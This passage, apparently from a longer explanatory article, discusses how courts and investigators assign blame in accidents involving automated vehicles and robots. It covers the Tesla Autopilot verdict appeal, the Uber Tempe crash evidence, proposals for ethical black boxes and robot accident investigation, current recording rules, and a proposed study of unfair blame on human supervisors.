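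Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief in July 2026 arguing that the verdict wrongly expands product liability by requiring carmakers to add non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total Tesla owes from $243 million to about $170 million.

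The jurors assigned the human twice as much fault as the company, a difference in the direction Awad and Levine's experiments would suggest. But they also punished the company heavily, so the verdict gives little support to the fear that juries will excuse manufacturers. A single verdict, still under appeal, can't show what juries usually do.

The difference from Tempe is partly due to the kind of proceeding. A civil jury can divide fault into percentages, while a criminal court must decide whether each defendant it tries is guilty. Uber also settled, so no jury weighed its conduct against Vasquez's. If the warehouse worker accepts a settlement, the supervisor may similarly be the only person whose conduct is examined in public.

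### What investigators need

The evidence in Tempe came from several sources, and each showed the conduct of different people.

| Record | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Uber's driving data | When the software detected Herzberg and why the car didn't brake |
| Camera facing the driver | Where Vasquez was looking |
| Streaming records that police obtained | What was playing on her phone |
| The tablet's log | That she had not been using the tablet |
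| Company documents and interviews | The removal of the second driver and the lack of checks |

The Volvo's recorders covered only 8 to 15 seconds. They would have shown the speed and braking, but not how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. Investigators needed Uber's data for that, and checked it against the Volvo's where the two overlapped. No recorder in the car could have shown why Uber had removed the second driver. If an investigator has only the robot's log and a video of the supervisor, the supervisor's mistake will be easier to see than the employer's.

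*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes that investigators examine accidents with robots in homes and public places as rigorously as air crashes. In one imagined case, a robot is supposed to call for help if an elderly woman falls, but a neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor and the robot wandering aimlessly. At present, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong, and even the manufacturer might lack the means to investigate.

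In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously record what a robot senses and the relevant internal state of its software. A later draft framework for investigating robot accidents combines recording equipment in the robot with a procedure for using the evidence, and was to be tested by staging accidents with real robots. An investigation should establish what happened, why, and what has to change. Investigators would consult witnesses and company documents as well as the recordings, and look for weaknesses in every layer of protection, from the robot's alarm to its regulator.

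In the warehouse, that would mean asking why the robot turned, why the worker was in the aisle and how many robots the supervisor was watching. An inquiry that looked only at the button would miss most of this. Winfield and colleagues cite a study of 25 severe robot accidents in Finland. Only about a fifth happened while the robot was running normally, and many happened while people were dealing with faults. The causes included inattentive operators and inadequate safeguards.

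Safety investigators usually keep their work separate from decisions about blame, because people speak more openly if their answers will not be used to punish them. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over the accident. This separation helps with answerability, since engineers can admit mistakes more freely. But an injured person who learns from an official report what went wrong may still have to prove it in court with other evidence.

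Current rules require only some of the necessary records. New cars in the European Union must have event data recorders, which store data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems for motorways requires a log of when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver did so. Neither rule applies to humanoid robots in warehouses.

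The EU's Machinery Regulation requires some machines to record data about their safety decisions. But if the humanoid's safety software never registered the box as a danger, it may have made no safety decision during the turn, leaving nothing to record. The Regulation also doesn't require a record of how many robots the supervisor was watching or whether she was looking at the right one. Without those records, she may be unable to show that she had no chance to react.

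### Measuring unfair blame

Researchers could test whether people blame a supervisor just for having a kill switch by showing them a video of a warehouse accident and varying only whether they are told she had half a second, three seconds or ten seconds to react. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, about 140 people per version would give the researchers a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference. If people blamed her as much for failing to act in half a second as in ten, they would be blaming her for having the switch, regardless of how much control it gave her. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with groups who hear arguments from both sides and have to agree on a verdict, because discussion might correct the mistake.

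To learn how often this happens, regulators would need a public register of robot accidents. Each entry would state how much time and information the operator had, what the company knew beforehand, and who was disciplined, sued or prosecuted. Winfield and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to get even basic statistics on robot accidents. If the register showed that companies disciplined operators equally often whether or not they had time to act, lawmakers could bar employers from punishing an operator for failing to stop a robot unless they prove she had a real chance to stop it.
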